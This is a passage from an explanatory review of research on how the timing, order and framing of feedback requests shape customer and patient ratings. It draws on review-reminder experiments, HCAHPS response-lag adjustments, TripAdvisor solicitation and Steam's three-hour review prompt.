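The ending mattered more in some later tests than in others. *Mental effort and discomfort* tested the peak-end rule with a demanding mental task and found that the average, the peak and the end each helped predict how much effort and discomfort people remembered. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) reviews the conditions under which the rule holds. One study found that the peak and the end predicted later evaluations over short delays but lost influence at some point between three and seven weeks, as people relied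 more on general knowledge about the event. Another asked people in three countries to evaluate whole days. Their average feeling over the day, weighted by how long each part lasted, best predicted their evaluations, and they largely ignored how the day ended.

So the rule probably applies better to a single tense support call than to a month of using a chatbot for small tasks. In an email survey sent two months after a purchase, the customer's general opinion of the brand may affect the answers more than how the purchase ended.

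### Question order and aspect ratings

The context of a survey question also includes the questions before it. In a 1991 experiment, Schwarz, Strack and Mai asked 100 people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The two answers correlated at 0.67 when the relationship question came first and at 0.32 when it came second. The researchers concluded that asking about the relationship first had brought it to mind, so people gave it more weight when judging their lives.

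*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), which repeated 28 psychology experiments in many laboratories, included this one, with 7,460 participants. The correlation was 0.38 when the relationship question came first and 0.44 when it came second, a small difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Some participants had already done other tasks, which could have obscured the effect, but among the 470 who answered these questions before anything else, the correlation was 0.41 in both orders.

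Schimmack and Oishi's meta-analysis of question-order experiments also found mostly small effects. Lucas cites their explanation that people who care about their relationship will think of it anyway when they judge their lives, so a reminder has little effect on their answers. A reminder about something minor, such as local buses, also has little effect because people don't consider it relevant. By this reasoning, order could matter more in product surveys, where customers may not know which features to consider until the survey lists them.

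Lucas does report one sizeable order effect from a large sample. Deaton found that Americans in a Gallup survey rated their lives moderately lower if the interviewer had first asked about politics. A single question in between that turned their attention back to their own lives removed the effect.

People's answers vary even when the context doesn't change. Lucas and two colleagues asked people about their life satisfaction at the beginning and end of a one-hour interview, and the two answers correlated at only 0.62. The questions in between appeared to have no major effect. Random variation like this averages out over thousands of people.

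Asking customers to rate separate aspects of an experience has a more reliable effect. *How Does Rating Specific Features of an Experience Alter Consumers' Overall Evaluations* (Mehr and Simmons, 2024) reports ten preregistered experiments. In the first, about 1,000 people imagined one good and one poor restaurant visit. Half gave only an overall rating, and half also rated the food, service, ambiance and value. Rating these aspects raised the overall score of the poor visit by 0.30 points on a five-star scale but hardly changed the score of the good one.

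The effect was smaller when people rated real experiences. Among 1,944 people who recalled a flawed meal or ride, those who also rated its aspects averaged 2.85 stars overall, compared with 2.69 for the others. People who looked at four paintings online, three mediocre and one bad, gave the gallery 3.43 stars if they also rated qualities such as originality and 3.24 if they did not.

Mehr and Simmons had people rate poor Airbnb stays from descriptions. Rating only the two worst aspects raised the overall score by 0.26 points, while rating only the two best left it about the same. This is evidence against the idea that the extra questions raise scores by reminding people of what went well. Mehr and Simmons conclude that people want to be honest without being harsh, and that someone who has already given the cleanliness one star no longer needs to use the overall rating to complain about it.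 In an earlier experiment by Schneider and colleagues, by contrast, asking about the weak story in a video of fighting stick figures lowered the overall rating. Mehr and Simmons suspect that viewers had not thought about the story until someone asked.

The higher ratings were also less informative. In the last experiment, people who rated the aspects of a poor restaurant gave it 3.43 out of ten overall, compared with 2.70 from those who gave only an overall rating, but both groups were equally unlikely to say they would go there or recommend it. The overall rating correlated with these intentions at 0.67 when people gave it alone and at 0.56 when they also rated the aspects. Mehr and Simmons report three further studies that found no significant effect. One was probably too small to detect an effect, and the other two let people choose any past experience to rate, and most chose a good one.

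These results make it harder to compare feedback collected at different times. If a company replaces a one-question pop-up with a later email survey that also asks about speed, accuracy and tone, and overall satisfaction rises, the added questions may explain the increase rather than the longer delay.

### Expecting to give a rating

A feedback request can also change people's judgement before they answer it. Ofir and Simonson compared customers who knew in advance that they would evaluate a service with customers who did not. *Asking for Trouble*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, summarises one of their studies, of 100 customers of a software service centre. Those who knew beforehand gave an average rating of 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.2 among those who did not. Expecting to evaluate lowered ratings in nearly 90% of roughly 20 studies.

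Ofir and Simonson varied the quality of the service and customers' expectations to test whether forewarned customers had simply paid closer attention and judged more accurately. They concluded that people who expect to evaluate something look especially for faults. Faults stand out, and people may believe that useful feedback should include some criticism. Customers with low initial expectations were an exception.

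Rating something continuously may do less harm. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* reports that viewers in the film experiment gave similar overall evaluations whether or not they had also rated each clip as it played. This suggests that the minute-by-minute ratings in the peak-end studies did not themselves create the memories. But a short film gives viewers little to check for faults, while a customer at a service centre can pay attention to the wait, the explanation and the repair.

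Ofir and Simonson told people in advance that they would be asked for feedback, which is a stronger cue than a chatbot's thumbs icons. Their result applies more directly to people a company has recruited to test a chatbot and rate each answer than to ordinary users.

### Prompts during the day

Researchers can avoid some problems of memory by asking people how they feel several times a day. In this method, called experience sampling, people usually get phone prompts asking a few questions about what they are doing, who they are with and how they feel. The day reconstruction method is a cheaper alternative, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and rate their feelings during each.

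Random prompts give every waking moment a known chance of selection. Long activities get more prompts than short ones, which is appropriate for measuring how people feel over the whole day. Event-triggered prompts appear on the phone after something happens, such as a meal, a conversation or an arrival at a new place. They suit questions about the event itself and capture rare events that random prompts would usually miss, but the average response describes only the moments that triggered a prompt.

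Lathia and colleagues (2013), in *Contextual Dissonance*, examined another case of request selection, in which phone sensors trigger the requests. Different triggers gave different estimates of how much time people spent on various behaviours. For instance, a phone that asks for a report when its microphone picks up a voice will collect many reports from sociable moments and few from a quiet evening alone.

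Prompting people at random times can still produce a biased sample of their moods, because they may answer less often in some moods than in others. Suppose someone is stressed 20% of the time and answers 80% of prompts when calm but only 60% when stressed. Of every 100 prompts, she answers 64 while calm and 12 while stressed, so about 16% of her answers come from times of stress. If she answered only 10% of prompts when stressed, that share would fall to about 3%.

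When someone misses a prompt, researchers have no record of their mood at that moment, so they cannot easily tell whether stress was the reason. They can check whether people who report stress at one prompt are more likely to miss the next, but this does not detect a quarrel that begins and ends between two answers. A heart-rate monitor could help fill the gap, although climbing stairs can also raise a person's pulse.

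Asking questions repeatedly may also change the answers. Baird and Lucas found that people who described their personality in several situations reported larger differences between those situations than people who described it in only one. Lucas suggests that frequent prompts might likewise lead people to emphasise how their feelings change. He also notes that ratings of life as a whole agree with reports from friends and family at least as well as day reconstruction ratings do. Asking closer to the experience reduces forgetting, but it doesn't always give a better measure of how someone's life is going.

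### Relevance to commercial ratings

Most of these experiments paid or recruited people to answer, so they measure how a rating changes but provide little evidence about who gives one. Of the 733 patients whom Redelmeier and colleagues approached, 682 agreed to take part, whereas a thumbs button can get clicks on fewer than 1% of replies. When Mehr and Simmons required a written comment along with the overall rating, 8% of their paid participants dropped out, compared with 2% of those asked only for a rating. Among those who finished, the people required to comment rated poor stays lower, but this may partly reflect who dropped out.

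Mood might affect people's ratings of products more than their ratings of their own lives. Mehr and Simmons cite research suggesting that context has more influence on weakly held opinions, and a customer may have no firm opinion of a chatbot after one conversation. Neither the small effects on life satisfaction nor the larger effects in older experiments show how big the difference would be.

The effect on a company's average rating also depends on how many respondents are affected. If a bad mood lowers a rating by 0.15 standard deviations and a fifth of respondents are in a bad mood, the average falls by 0.03 standard deviations. If the system asks for feedback only after arguments, and everyone it asks is in a bad mood, the average falls by the full 0.15. This excludes any drop due to anger that the chatbot caused, which is a fair reason for a lower rating.

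## Field studies of when customers are asked

A company can test timing by sending some customers a request the next day and others the same request two weeks later. *Ask for reviews at the right time* (2023) reports two randomised experiments of this kind, which Jung, Ryu, Han and Cho ran with just over 300,000 customers of two South Korean online marketplaces.

### Reminders after different delays

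*Wait Just a Minute* (Jung, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments on the timing of review reminders. In one, the researchers used the app of a marketplace for tours and activities to remind 4,085 customers to post a review one, five, nine or 13 days after the activity. Each delay had its own control group that got no reminder, with 4,038 customers across these groups. The other experiment, at a fashion retailer, had 291,954 customers and delays of 16 to 30 hours, 30 to 40 hours, seven days and 14 days.

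Early reminders reduced the number of reviews. *Seeking reviews from online buyers?* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2023) reports that 6.32% of travel customers who got a reminder the next day posted a review within a week, compared with 12% of the control group. The table below combines rounded travel figures from Near Media's *When Is the Right Time to Ask for Customer Reviews?* with the earliest and latest results from the fashion retailer.

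| Experiment and delay | Posted without a reminder | Posted with a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Travel, next day | 12% | 6% |
| Travel, 5 days | 6% | 3% |
| Travel, 9 days | 2% | 3% |
| Travel, 13 days | 1% | 2% |
| Fashion, 16 to 30 hours | 7.78% | 7.31% |
| Fashion, 14 days | 1.32% | 2.16% |

W. P. Carey School of Business treats the nine-day result as no difference. At 13 or 14 days, reminders clearly helped in both experiments.

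Jung and colleagues explain this pattern by two opposing effects. A reminder can feel like pressure, so people who had already meant to write a review may decide not to, a reaction psychologists call reactance. But a reminder can also prompt customers who meant to write a review and forgot, which matters more as time passes. Early reminders put off younger fashion customers more than older ones, and the researchers suggest that younger people are quicker to feel pressured. The experiments varied whether and when customers got a reminder, but not how much pressure it put on them, so they cannot show that reactance was the cause. A customer might instead dismiss the notification because she hasn't tried the coat on yet, and never come back to it.

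Without the control groups, a company could easily conclude, wrongly, that asking at once works best. Among travel customers who got reminders, about three times as many posted after one day as after 13. *Encouraging online review posting with push notification*, an earlier preliminary analysis by the same team, did find that longer delays lowered the chance of a review, although not within the first three days.

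In *When to Ask Customers for Feedback*, Jung and colleagues report that the timing of reminders had a negligible effect on the ratings, sentiment and length of reviews, but some effect on how specific they were.

The fashion experiment provides most of the evidence on ratings. If its eight groups were about equal in size, the 14-day groups produced roughly 480 reviews without a reminder and 790 with one. Assuming ratings vary by about one star, that is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.16 stars. The corresponding travel groups would have produced only about 10 and 20 reviews, too few to detect even a fairly large difference.

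About two in five of the reviews that followed a 14-day reminder to fashion customers came from people who would not otherwise have posted then. If those people had rated their purchases half a star lower than the others did, the average would have fallen by about 0.19 stars. It did not fall that much, so the reminder probably brought in customers much like those who were already posting. Both groups could still differ from the 98% who posted nothing.

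The day of the week can also affect who answers. *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews* (Bayerl, Schoenmueller and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 400 million reviews from 33 platforms and found that weekend ratings were on average 0.04 stars lower than weekday ratings. People are usually in a better mood at weekends, so mood alone would predict the opposite. The main reason seems to be response selection. People who reviewed only at weekends gave ratings about 0.05 points lower than people who reviewed only on weekdays. Among people who did both, the gap was about 0.03 points and appeared on fewer platforms.

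Bayerl and colleagues also ran two randomised tests. In one, they invited 500 members of an online research panel to write reviews on a Wednesday and another 500 on a Saturday. They got 380 usable responses on the Wednesday, averaging 4.12 stars, and 281 on the Saturday, averaging 4.07. The Saturday respondents had previously written fewer reviews, although the two invited groups had been similar. In the other test, a software review site emailed 12,500 users, half on each day, and received 70 reviews. Ratings averaged 8.03 for the Wednesday emails and 7.61 for the Saturday ones.

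Chance could explain the difference in ratings in both tests, and the researchers estimate that the second needed about 3,000 respondents. They still advise companies to send requests only on weekdays, to avoid negative weekend reviews. A company that did this would be deliberately choosing when to ask in order to get better reviews, and if it worked, its score would rise without any change in its product.

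### Studies that found changes over time

Earlier research on services suggested that delay affects the ratings themselves. In *Survey timing and consumer perceptions of service quality*, O'Neill and Palmer (2001) review their studies of hospitality, tourism and higher education in Western Australia. They argue that people's views of a service may change after they leave, and that a company should care most about what customers think when they next decide whether to buy. In their view, surveying customers as they leave may reveal little about who will come back.

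Palmer and O'Neill (2003), in *The effects of perceptual processes on the measurement of service quality*, followed visitors to an adventure theme park and found that they rated its quality lower as time passed. Ratings fell least for the things that mattered most to visitors and for physical features of the park. Visitors whose ratings changed also tended to change what they intended to do in future.

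These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Jung and colleagues, because the studies measured different effects. Jung and colleagues compared reviews written with and without a reminder. Suppose that every customer's opinion of a tour falls by a fifth of a star within two weeks. Customers who post on day 13 will give lower ratings whether or not they got a reminder, so the difference between the two groups will be zero. The experiments therefore show that reminders don't change ratings much, but they provide much weaker evidence about whether opinions change with time.

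The theme-park study could detect such a change because it measured the same visitors more than once. But answering one questionnaire may affect the answers to the next, and visitors who expect further questions may judge more harshly, so the surveying itself could have caused part of the decline.

A cleaner test would ask different people at different times, in the same way, and get answers from most of them. Saal and colleagues came close in a 2005 Swiss study of anaesthesia care. They mailed questionnaires to three groups of patients, each at a different time: one, five or nine weeks after leaving hospital. Bjertnaes (2012), in *The association between survey timing and patient-reported experiences with hospitals*, calls it the best-designed study of the question and reports that it found little link between timing and satisfaction. The Swiss study was fairly small and covered a single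 hospital.

The kind of service might explain why the results differ. The length of the delay does not, because nine weeks is much longer than the two weeks in the reminder experiments. A theme-park visitor judges excitement and fun, which may fade in memory, while a patient who woke up safely from an anaesthetic has little reason to change her mind. The travel experiment is the closest comparison with the theme park, but it has too few late reviews to show whether this explanation is right.

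### Quality that shows only later

Delay should matter most when customers cannot judge a service straight away. *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (Fay and Kozehgaran, 2025) distinguishes experience quality from credence quality. Experience quality is what customers notice during a visit, such as friendliness, speed and atmosphere. Credence quality is what they have to take on trust, such as whether a mechanic repaired the brakes correctly or a financial adviser gave sound advice. Customers may not discover credence quality until weeks or months later, if ever, so a rating given at the counter mainly measures experience quality.

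This information effect can change which business looks better. Take two hypothetical garages, and suppose that customers end up satisfied only if they liked the service and the repair lasts a year. If liking the service and having a lasting repair are unrelated, the results are as follows:

| | Liked the service on the day | Repair lasts a year | Satisfied after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garage A | 95% | 80% | 76% |
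| Garage B | 85% | 95% | 81% |

A survey on the day of the repair puts garage A ten points ahead, but one a year later puts garage B five points ahead, even though neither garage has changed. A survey after one week would add little, because most of the bad repairs would not have failed yet. The right delay depends on how long customers need to find out whether a repair has worked.

Jung and colleagues apply similar reasoning to purchases. They expect early reminders to do less harm for goods such as paper towels, which people understand at once, than for restaurants, beauty salons and travel. Their results fit this expectation. Next-day reminders halved reviews for tours and activities, while the earliest reminders cut fashion reviews by only 6%. But the two businesses also differ in their customers and apps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of product.

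Ratings can also affect the service. In a mathematical model by Fay and Kozehgaran, a business decides whether to collect immediate ratings and how to pay its workers. A worker divides effort between pleasing customers and doing technical work they can't see, and customers decide whether to return. The ratings don't reward the technical work, so the worker does it out of concern for customers. Paying for high scores can draw effort away from it. For example, a mechanic might take ten minutes from checking the brakes to chat with the customer.

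In the model, immediate ratings can still be especially valuable in technical trades if workers already do solid technical work, because a little more attention to customers can then turn an acceptable visit into a satisfying one. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and Fay and Kozehgaran did not measure how often real businesses face either situation.

### Patient surveys and hospital scores

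Hospitals are useful for studying delay because they record when each patient went home. Most earlier studies found that patients gave lower ratings when asked later, but Bjertnaes points out that nearly all of these studies also changed the method of asking between measurements. For example, if patients fill in a form at the clinic and later answer by post, the change of setting could explain the lower ratings.

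A postal survey of patients from 63 Norwegian hospitals received 10,912 responses. Because the hospitals were delayed in sending patient details, the questionnaires went out between one and 41 days after discharge, or 12 days on average. Patients who were sent the questionnaire later tended to give lower scores on three of six scales, which covered doctors, information about examinations, and organisation. The differences were small, at roughly half a point out of 100 for each additional standard deviation of delay (about six days).

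Bjertnaes also measured how long patants took to reply after the questionnaire was mailed. Slower responders tended to give lower scores on five of the six scales. On the doctors scale, scores were 1.2 points lower for each standard deviation increase in reply time, almost three times the difference for mailing delay. Because the survey team controls the mailing date but patients decide how quickly to reply, the stronger link with reply time suggests that much of the pattern comes from differences between early and late responders. However, slow responders also had more time to change their minds.

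Other surveys have also found differences between early and late responders. *It takes patience and persistence to get negative feedback about patients’ experiences* describes a US survey of nearly 20,000 patients in which the first 30% to respond differed from the rest on nine of 13 scales. It also cites a British survey of about 80,000 surgical patients, in which late responders were slightly more likely to report poor outcomes. A hospital that stops collecting answers early may therefore look better than one that waits for late responses.

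The official US survey of hospital patients, HCAHPS, corrects for this. In 2022 its scores determined 25% of the payments in a government incentive programme for hospitals, according to *Survey Protocols, Response Rates, and Representation of Underserved Patients*.

HCAHPS's *Patient-mix Coefficients for October 2026* (2026) sets out how response percentiles are calculated for patients who left hospital in 2025. Each month, the survey's statisticians rank a hospital's completed surveys by lag, the number of days between discharge and response, and divide each rank by the month's sample size. The sample includes people who never reply, so if 28 out of 100 patients respond, their percentiles run from 1 to 28 and average about 14. The national average was 13.93.

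The adjustment to a hospital's score is

$$\text{adjustment} = a \times (h - m)$$

where *h* is the hospital's average response percentile, *m* is the national average, and *a* is the adjustment per percentile. For the share of patients who give the hospital the most positive overall rating, *a* is +0.16 percentage points. Across the 11 published measures it ranges from +0.06, for information about symptoms, to +0.31, for the responsiveness of staff. The sign is positive because later responders give fewer top ratings, so the correction raises the scores of hospitals with more of them.

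For a hospital where 40% of patients reply, the average percentile is about 20. A modest correction raises its overall rating by 0.16 × (20 − 13.93), or about one percentage point, and its score for staff responsiveness by 1.9 points. A hospital where 10% reply has an average percentile of about 5 and loses 1.4 points on the overall rating. Within a hospital where 28% reply, the last person to respond is about 4.5 percentage points less likely than the first to give the top overall rating, other things being equal. One step down in self-rated health, such as from good to fair, lowers that chance by 5.1 points.

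Late responders are nearly as likely as early ones to give the lowest overall ratings, and the adjustment for that share is only 0.01 points per percentile. They give slightly fewer top ratings, so almost all of that difference is made up by middling ratings.

Because this adjustment uses ranks, it deals mainly with differences between early and late responders. If a hospital contacted every patient a week later and the same people replied in the same order, every lag would grow by seven days but the ranks would stay the same. The hospital would get no extra adjustment, even if the added week had lowered everyone's ratings. Bjertnaes recommends considering an adjustment for the mailing delay itself when hospitals send their questionnaires at different times.

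### How asking changes later behaviour

O'Neill and Palmer wanted surveys to predict whether customers would return, but a survey can also influence that decision. *The Scope and Persistence of Mere-Measurement Effects* (Dholakia and Morwitz, 2002) reports a field experiment at a financial services company in which measuring customers' satisfaction changed what they bought, how likely they were to leave and how profitable they were.

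A year after being surveyed, customers were more than three times as likely as those not surveyed to have opened new accounts and less than half as likely to have left, according to a *Harvard Business Review* article by Dholakia and Morwitz that the consultancy Genroe quotes. The gap was widest several months after the survey and lasted all year. One explanation is that the questions led people to form an opinion they would not otherwise have formed, and that they later acted on it. A customer who has just told an interviewer that she is happy with her bank may think of it first when she needs a loan.

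Other companies should not expect effects of this size, because the study covered only highly satisfied customers of one company. Dholakia and Morwitz acknowledge this limitation in a passage quoted by CustomerThink. Asking unhappy customers for their opinion might remind them why they wanted to leave.

Comparing people who answer surveys with people who do not can also exaggerate the effect, because loyal customers may be more willing to answer. *The Impact of Survey Participation on Subsequent Customer Behavior* considers this explanation and concludes that taking part does change purchases, although selective response could explain some of the link.

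Dholakia, Singh and Westbrook ran two field experiments and a laboratory experiment on quick oil changes for *Understanding the Effects of Post-Service Experience Surveys on Delay and Acceleration* (2010). Customers who took part in a survey waited longer before their next visit, but then came back sooner for later ones. According to strategy+business, the surveys also made them feel better about the visit they had just made. Dholakia and colleagues attribute the pattern to conclusions that customers draw while answering, and warn companies not to survey the same people too often.

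Rice Business' *Customer Satisfaction Surveys Can Change What You Buy Next* describes a comparison from this research between 5,225 customers who had completed a survey and 6,148 whom the company had never invited to take one. Customers chose whether to complete the survey, so those who did may have been more loyal to begin with. That could explain why they later returned more quickly, but it would not easily explain why they initially took longer to return. The initial delay is therefore more convincing evidence that the survey itself had an effect.

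Companies often check ratings against later use, as the researchers at Meta did with hearts, assuming that people come back to products they like. If giving a rating itself makes people more likely to come back, the link between ratings and later use will look stronger than it should. Tapping a heart probably has less influence than answering a satisfaction survey, but none of these field experiments tested hearts.

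Suppose a company asks for a rating only after successful sessions, and its users each have a 45% chance of returning that week whether or not the session succeeded. If being asked raises this chance to 50%, users with ratings will return more often than those without. The company may conclude that successful sessions bring people back, when the rating request caused the difference.

Comparing only people who gave ratings removes any effect of answering that is the same for everyone, but not one that makes satisfied users more likely to return and dissatisfied users more likely to leave. Such an effect would make ratings predict these users' behaviour better than their satisfaction would have if nobody had asked.

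The car-servicing results suggest that a company checking return visits after a month might find that surveyed customers come back less often, while a check later in the year might show the opposite. A randomised test that withholds the request from some customers would need to cover both periods. It should also count everyone the company invited, including those who ignored the request, because counting only those who answered would reintroduce the difference in loyalty between customers who answer and those who don't.

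## Review platforms before and after they began to ask

Reviews that customers write unprompted are mostly very good or very bad. According to Columbia Business School, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl found this pattern in over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms, including Amazon, Yelp and Expedia. A graph of the ratings often looks like a J, with a short column at one star, little in the middle and a tall column at five stars.

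### Why unsolicited reviews are extreme

The J shape could simply reflect what customers think, because people buy things they expect to like and most purchases turn out well. *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2019) attributes it mainly to response selection, since people with strong opinions are more likely to write. In one test from *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?* (Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin, 2019), people who had to review their most recent product experience gave less extreme ratings than people who could choose any past experience.

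A hotel group with more than 4,000 hotels provided a more direct test, because it knew what guests thought even if they never posted a review. It emailed guests a private satisfaction survey, usually two days after checkout. From 2014 it also asked a randomly chosen quarter of those who completed the survey to post a public review on its website. The others could still find the website and write one themselves. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, analysed 389,789 of these surveys. The estimates imply the following chances of posting a review:

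| Private rating out of ten | Not asked | Asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 59% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% |

Without a request, the unhappiest guests were more than six times as likely to post as guests who gave a seven, but only 1.6 times as likely when asked. The request made everyone more likely to post, but it had the largest relative effect on guests with moderate opinions.

Karaman measured how well the reviews represented the guests with a standard formula for the difference between two distributions:

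$$D = \sum_s \alpha_s \log\frac{\alpha_s}{\beta_s}$$

Here α is the share of all surveyed guests who privately gave the rating *s*, and β is the share of reviewers who did. *D* is zero if the two distributions are the same. *D* was 0.078 for guests who posted unprompted and 0.016 for those who posted after a request.

Yet the request did not make the average more accurate. Karaman estimated that a typical hotel's true average was 4.41 stars, and that its public average would be 4.51 if it asked every guest for a review and 4.49 if it asked none. Without requests, the excess of angry reviews partly offsets the excess of delighted ones, so the average stays fairly close to the true one even though the reviews exaggerate how much guests disagree.

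The results apply to guests who were willing to answer a survey, about 2% of those invited. These guests may also have been unusually willing to post, since people who have just agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one.

### Seeing other people's reviews

The two groups of hotel guests also wrote in different settings. Those who went to the website on their own saw the hotel's average rating beside the review form, while those who followed the request did not. Among guests who had privately given the hotel two out of ten, 96% of those asked posted the equivalent one-star rating, compared with 60% of those who came on their own. The rest of both groups posted higher ratings.

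Karaman attributes this to conformity, because guests changed their ratings more when their private opinion was further from the displayed average. The review form seems to explain little of the difference. It filled in the star rating for guests who had been asked, but the two groups were about equally likely to change a private rating that already matched the average.

In a simulation of a typical hotel, conformity made the unsolicited reviews more representative, reducing *D* from 0.066 to 0.033. Angry guests were overrepresented among the reviewers, but some of them softened their ratings to conform.

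Askalidis, Kim and Malthouse (2017), in *Understanding and overcoming biases in online review systems*, proposed emailing a random sample of buyers and hiding existing reviews from them while they write. According to Chen and colleagues, data from four large retailers showed that ratings from emailed customers were up to half a star higher than unprompted ratings, and stayed stable over time while unprompted ratings fell. A retailer's average rating can therefore rise when it starts sending such emails, even if its products have not improved.

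### Reminding people with moderate opinions

People with moderate experiences may post less because they have little to gain from it, or because they soon forget. Brandes and colleagues tested these explanations with a European travel website. In their model, a group of *N* travellers has a daily chance *r* of posting. Those who do not post have a chance φ of dropping the idea that day. The expected number of reviews on day *t* is

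$$E[P_t] = N r\,[(1-r)(1-\varphi)]^{\,t-1}$$

Suppose 1,000 travellers had an extreme experience and 1,000 had a moderate one. Each day, 1% of the people in each group who are still considering a review post one, and then 5% of those remaining in the extreme group and 20% of those remaining in the moderate group drop the idea. On the sixth day, the extreme group writes 70% of new reviews. If an email after the fifth day reminds everyone who has not posted, that share falls to 50%. If people with extreme experiences instead posted more only because they cared more, a reminder would normally increase their share.

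The website randomly sent its first email one, two, five or nine days after travellers returned. This let Brandes and colleagues compare reviews written on the same day by people who had and had not received one. The experiment covered 189,842 bookings and 35,238 reviews. The researchers counted ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 6 on the six-point scale as extreme. On the first day, 55% of reviews by travellers who had received the email were extreme, compared with 61% of reviews by those who had not yet received it. The email reduced the shares of both very good and very bad ratings, so the average stayed much the same in most comparisons.

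This supports forgetting as part of the explanation but doesn't rule out the others. The email might also have changed what people wrote, since reviews that followed it were shorter and used more positive emotional language. The researchers could not observe how the same person would have rated the hotel without the email.

### Requests that replace other reviews

In 2012, TripAdvisor launched a programme that let hotels collect reviews from their guests and publish them with a notice that the hotel had requested them. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Review Solicitation*, compared the hotels' reviews on TripAdvisor with reviews on Expedia, using more than 700,000 reviews. Hotels that joined received 34.3% more reviews a month, and their average rating rose by 0.151 stars. Reviews became 16.9% shorter and shifted from specific details to general impressions, and guests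 wrote 15.5% fewer unprompted reviews.

These figures imply that a hotel that received 100 unprompted reviews before joining would receive roughly 85 unprompted and 50 solicited ones afterward. If the average unprompted rating stayed the same, the solicited ratings must have averaged about 0.4 stars higher than the unprompted ones to raise the overall average by 0.151 stars, a gap close to the one at the retailers.

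HKUST (2025), the university where one of the researchers works, gives two possible reasons for the fall in unprompted reviews. Some guests may have answered the request instead of writing on their own, and others may have lost interest in helping once the hotel asked.

Karaman found signs of a similar shift between websites. For one week in January 2014, the hotel group tried out its requests at about 250 randomly chosen hotels. Over the next four months, those in the United States received an estimated 48% fewer one-star reviews on TripAdvisor than they otherwise would have, while other ratings did not change significantly. Unhappy guests may have complained on the hotel's website and felt no need to complain again on TripAdvisor. The 48% estimate is uncertain because, judging from the coefficients, these hotels received only about 44 one-star reviews before the trial and 27 after it. It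 would also be surprising if a single week of requests had such a large and lasting effect.

The higher averages on TripAdvisor contrast with the nearly unchanged averages in the two experiments with hotel guests. This may be because the experimenters randomised who got a request, whereas TripAdvisor hotels chose whether to join its request service. Karaman avoided data from that service because of press reports that hotels were inviting only guests they expected to praise them.

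### Rain on the day of the review

Even without a request, the weather on the day someone writes can affect both the rating and the number of reviews. Brandes and Dover (2022), in *Offline Context Affects Online Reviews*, matched 12 years of hotel bookings and reviews with the weather at travellers' homes. They found 6.5% more reviews on rainy days, with ratings 0.1 points lower. That drop is 59% of the gap between four- and five-star hotels in their data, which was only about 0.17 points.

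Their explanation combines a state effect with response selection. Rain may lower ratings by putting people in a worse mood, and it may also keep them indoors with time to write. Consistent with this, an analysis of almost 300,000 review texts found that reviews from rainy days were less positive but longer and more detailed. The extra reviewers might also have been less satisfied to begin with, as weekend reviewers seem to be.

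*How rainy-day blues affect customers' evaluation behavior* matched reviews from a booking platform with hourly weather data and also found lower ratings while it was raining. But people in that study put less effort into their written comments when it rained, so the evidence that rain gives reviewers more time is mixed. Weather could affect ratings even though its effects on life satisfaction are tiny, since people probably have firmer opinions about their lives than about a hotel they visited last month.

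A tenth of a point matters little to a hotel whose guests write reviews in all kinds of weather, but it could matter more to a company that emails all its customers on one rainy Monday and compares their answers with those from a sunny week.

### Steam's prompt after three hours

Reviewers on the video game store Steam either recommend a game or do not, and the store displays the percentage of positive reviews. On 30 October 2019, Steam released a new version of its library, the part of the software where players open their games. When players opened the page for a game they had recently played but not reviewed, the software asked whether they would like to review it. According to Chen and colleagues, the number of reviews posted each day rose from about 17,000 to about 70,000.

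Steam says only that the question appears after someone has played for a period of time. Chen and colleagues inferred the exact trigger from the playtime shown on each review. After the launch, their data contain 2,316 reviews by players with 179 minutes of play and 11,163 by players with 180 minutes. Before the launch, the figures were 3,255 and 3,390. They searched for the largest jump in a random half of the games, repeated this 40 times, and found it at 180 minutes every time. Smaller jumps appear at 10 and 30 hours.

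The researchers analysed 21.6 million reviews of 315 popular games using a difference-in-discontinuities design. It compares reviews written just before and just after three hours of play, when players should otherwise be much alike, then subtracts any gap that existed before the new library launched. The result measures the effect of the prompt only if nothing else changed at exactly three hours of play when the library launched.

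After the launch, there were 4.25 times as many reviews in the half-hour above the threshold as in the half-hour below it, whereas the two numbers had been almost equal before. The share of positive reviews jumped by 7.4 percentage points at the threshold after the launch and by 0.8 points before it, so the estimated effect is 6.6 points.

Reviews are not marked to show whether they followed a prompt. If players on both sides of the threshold would have reviewed at similar rates without the prompt, about 96% of the added reviews were positive, compared with 86% of reviews by players just below it. The 96% estimate ranged from 94% to 99% when the researchers varied their assumptions about players who would have reviewed anyway.

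### Players who stayed

A trigger based on use leaves out people who stop early. Before the launch, 65% of reviews written in the first two hours were positive, compared with 81% of all reviews. The prompt therefore adds reviews mostly from people who liked the game enough to continue. In the 271 games with enough reviews in both periods, positive reviews per day nearly tripled, while negative reviews rose by a quarter.

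Early quitting cannot explain the jump at the threshold, because players with two hours and 50 minutes had stayed almost as long as those with three hours and ten. The prompt seems to have brought in satisfied players who would not otherwise have written a review. The prompt also appears only when someone opens the game's page again. Reviewers just above the threshold were about 12 percentage points more likely than those just below it to play for at least another hour, after subtracting the earlier gap.

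The same rule affects which players Steam asks for their opinion when a game changes. Steam asks players who barely notice an update and keep playing, but never those who abandon the game after two hours because the update made it unplayable.

Steam may also invite players who left a negative review and kept playing to update it. These requests can lead players to change negative reviews to positive ones, but not the reverse. Chen and colleagues got similar results when they excluded edited reviews, so these updates do not explain their main findings.

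### Why the score moved less

Game developers and buyers also use recent reviews to notice when a game gets worse. Chen and colleagues used reviews from the first two hours of play as a reference, because those players do not see the prompt. They then measured pass-through, or how much of a monthly change in these early reviews also appears in reviews by players with more hours. With a pass-through of 0.73, a ten-point fall in the share of positive early reviews goes with a 7.3-point fall in the later reviews.

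| Measure | 2–3 hours, before → after launch | 3–4 hours, before → after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 0.81 → 0.64 | 0.73 → 0.18 |
| Label drops in bad months | 47% → 41% | 42% → 12% |
| Label drops in calm months | 18% → 11% | 14% → 8% |
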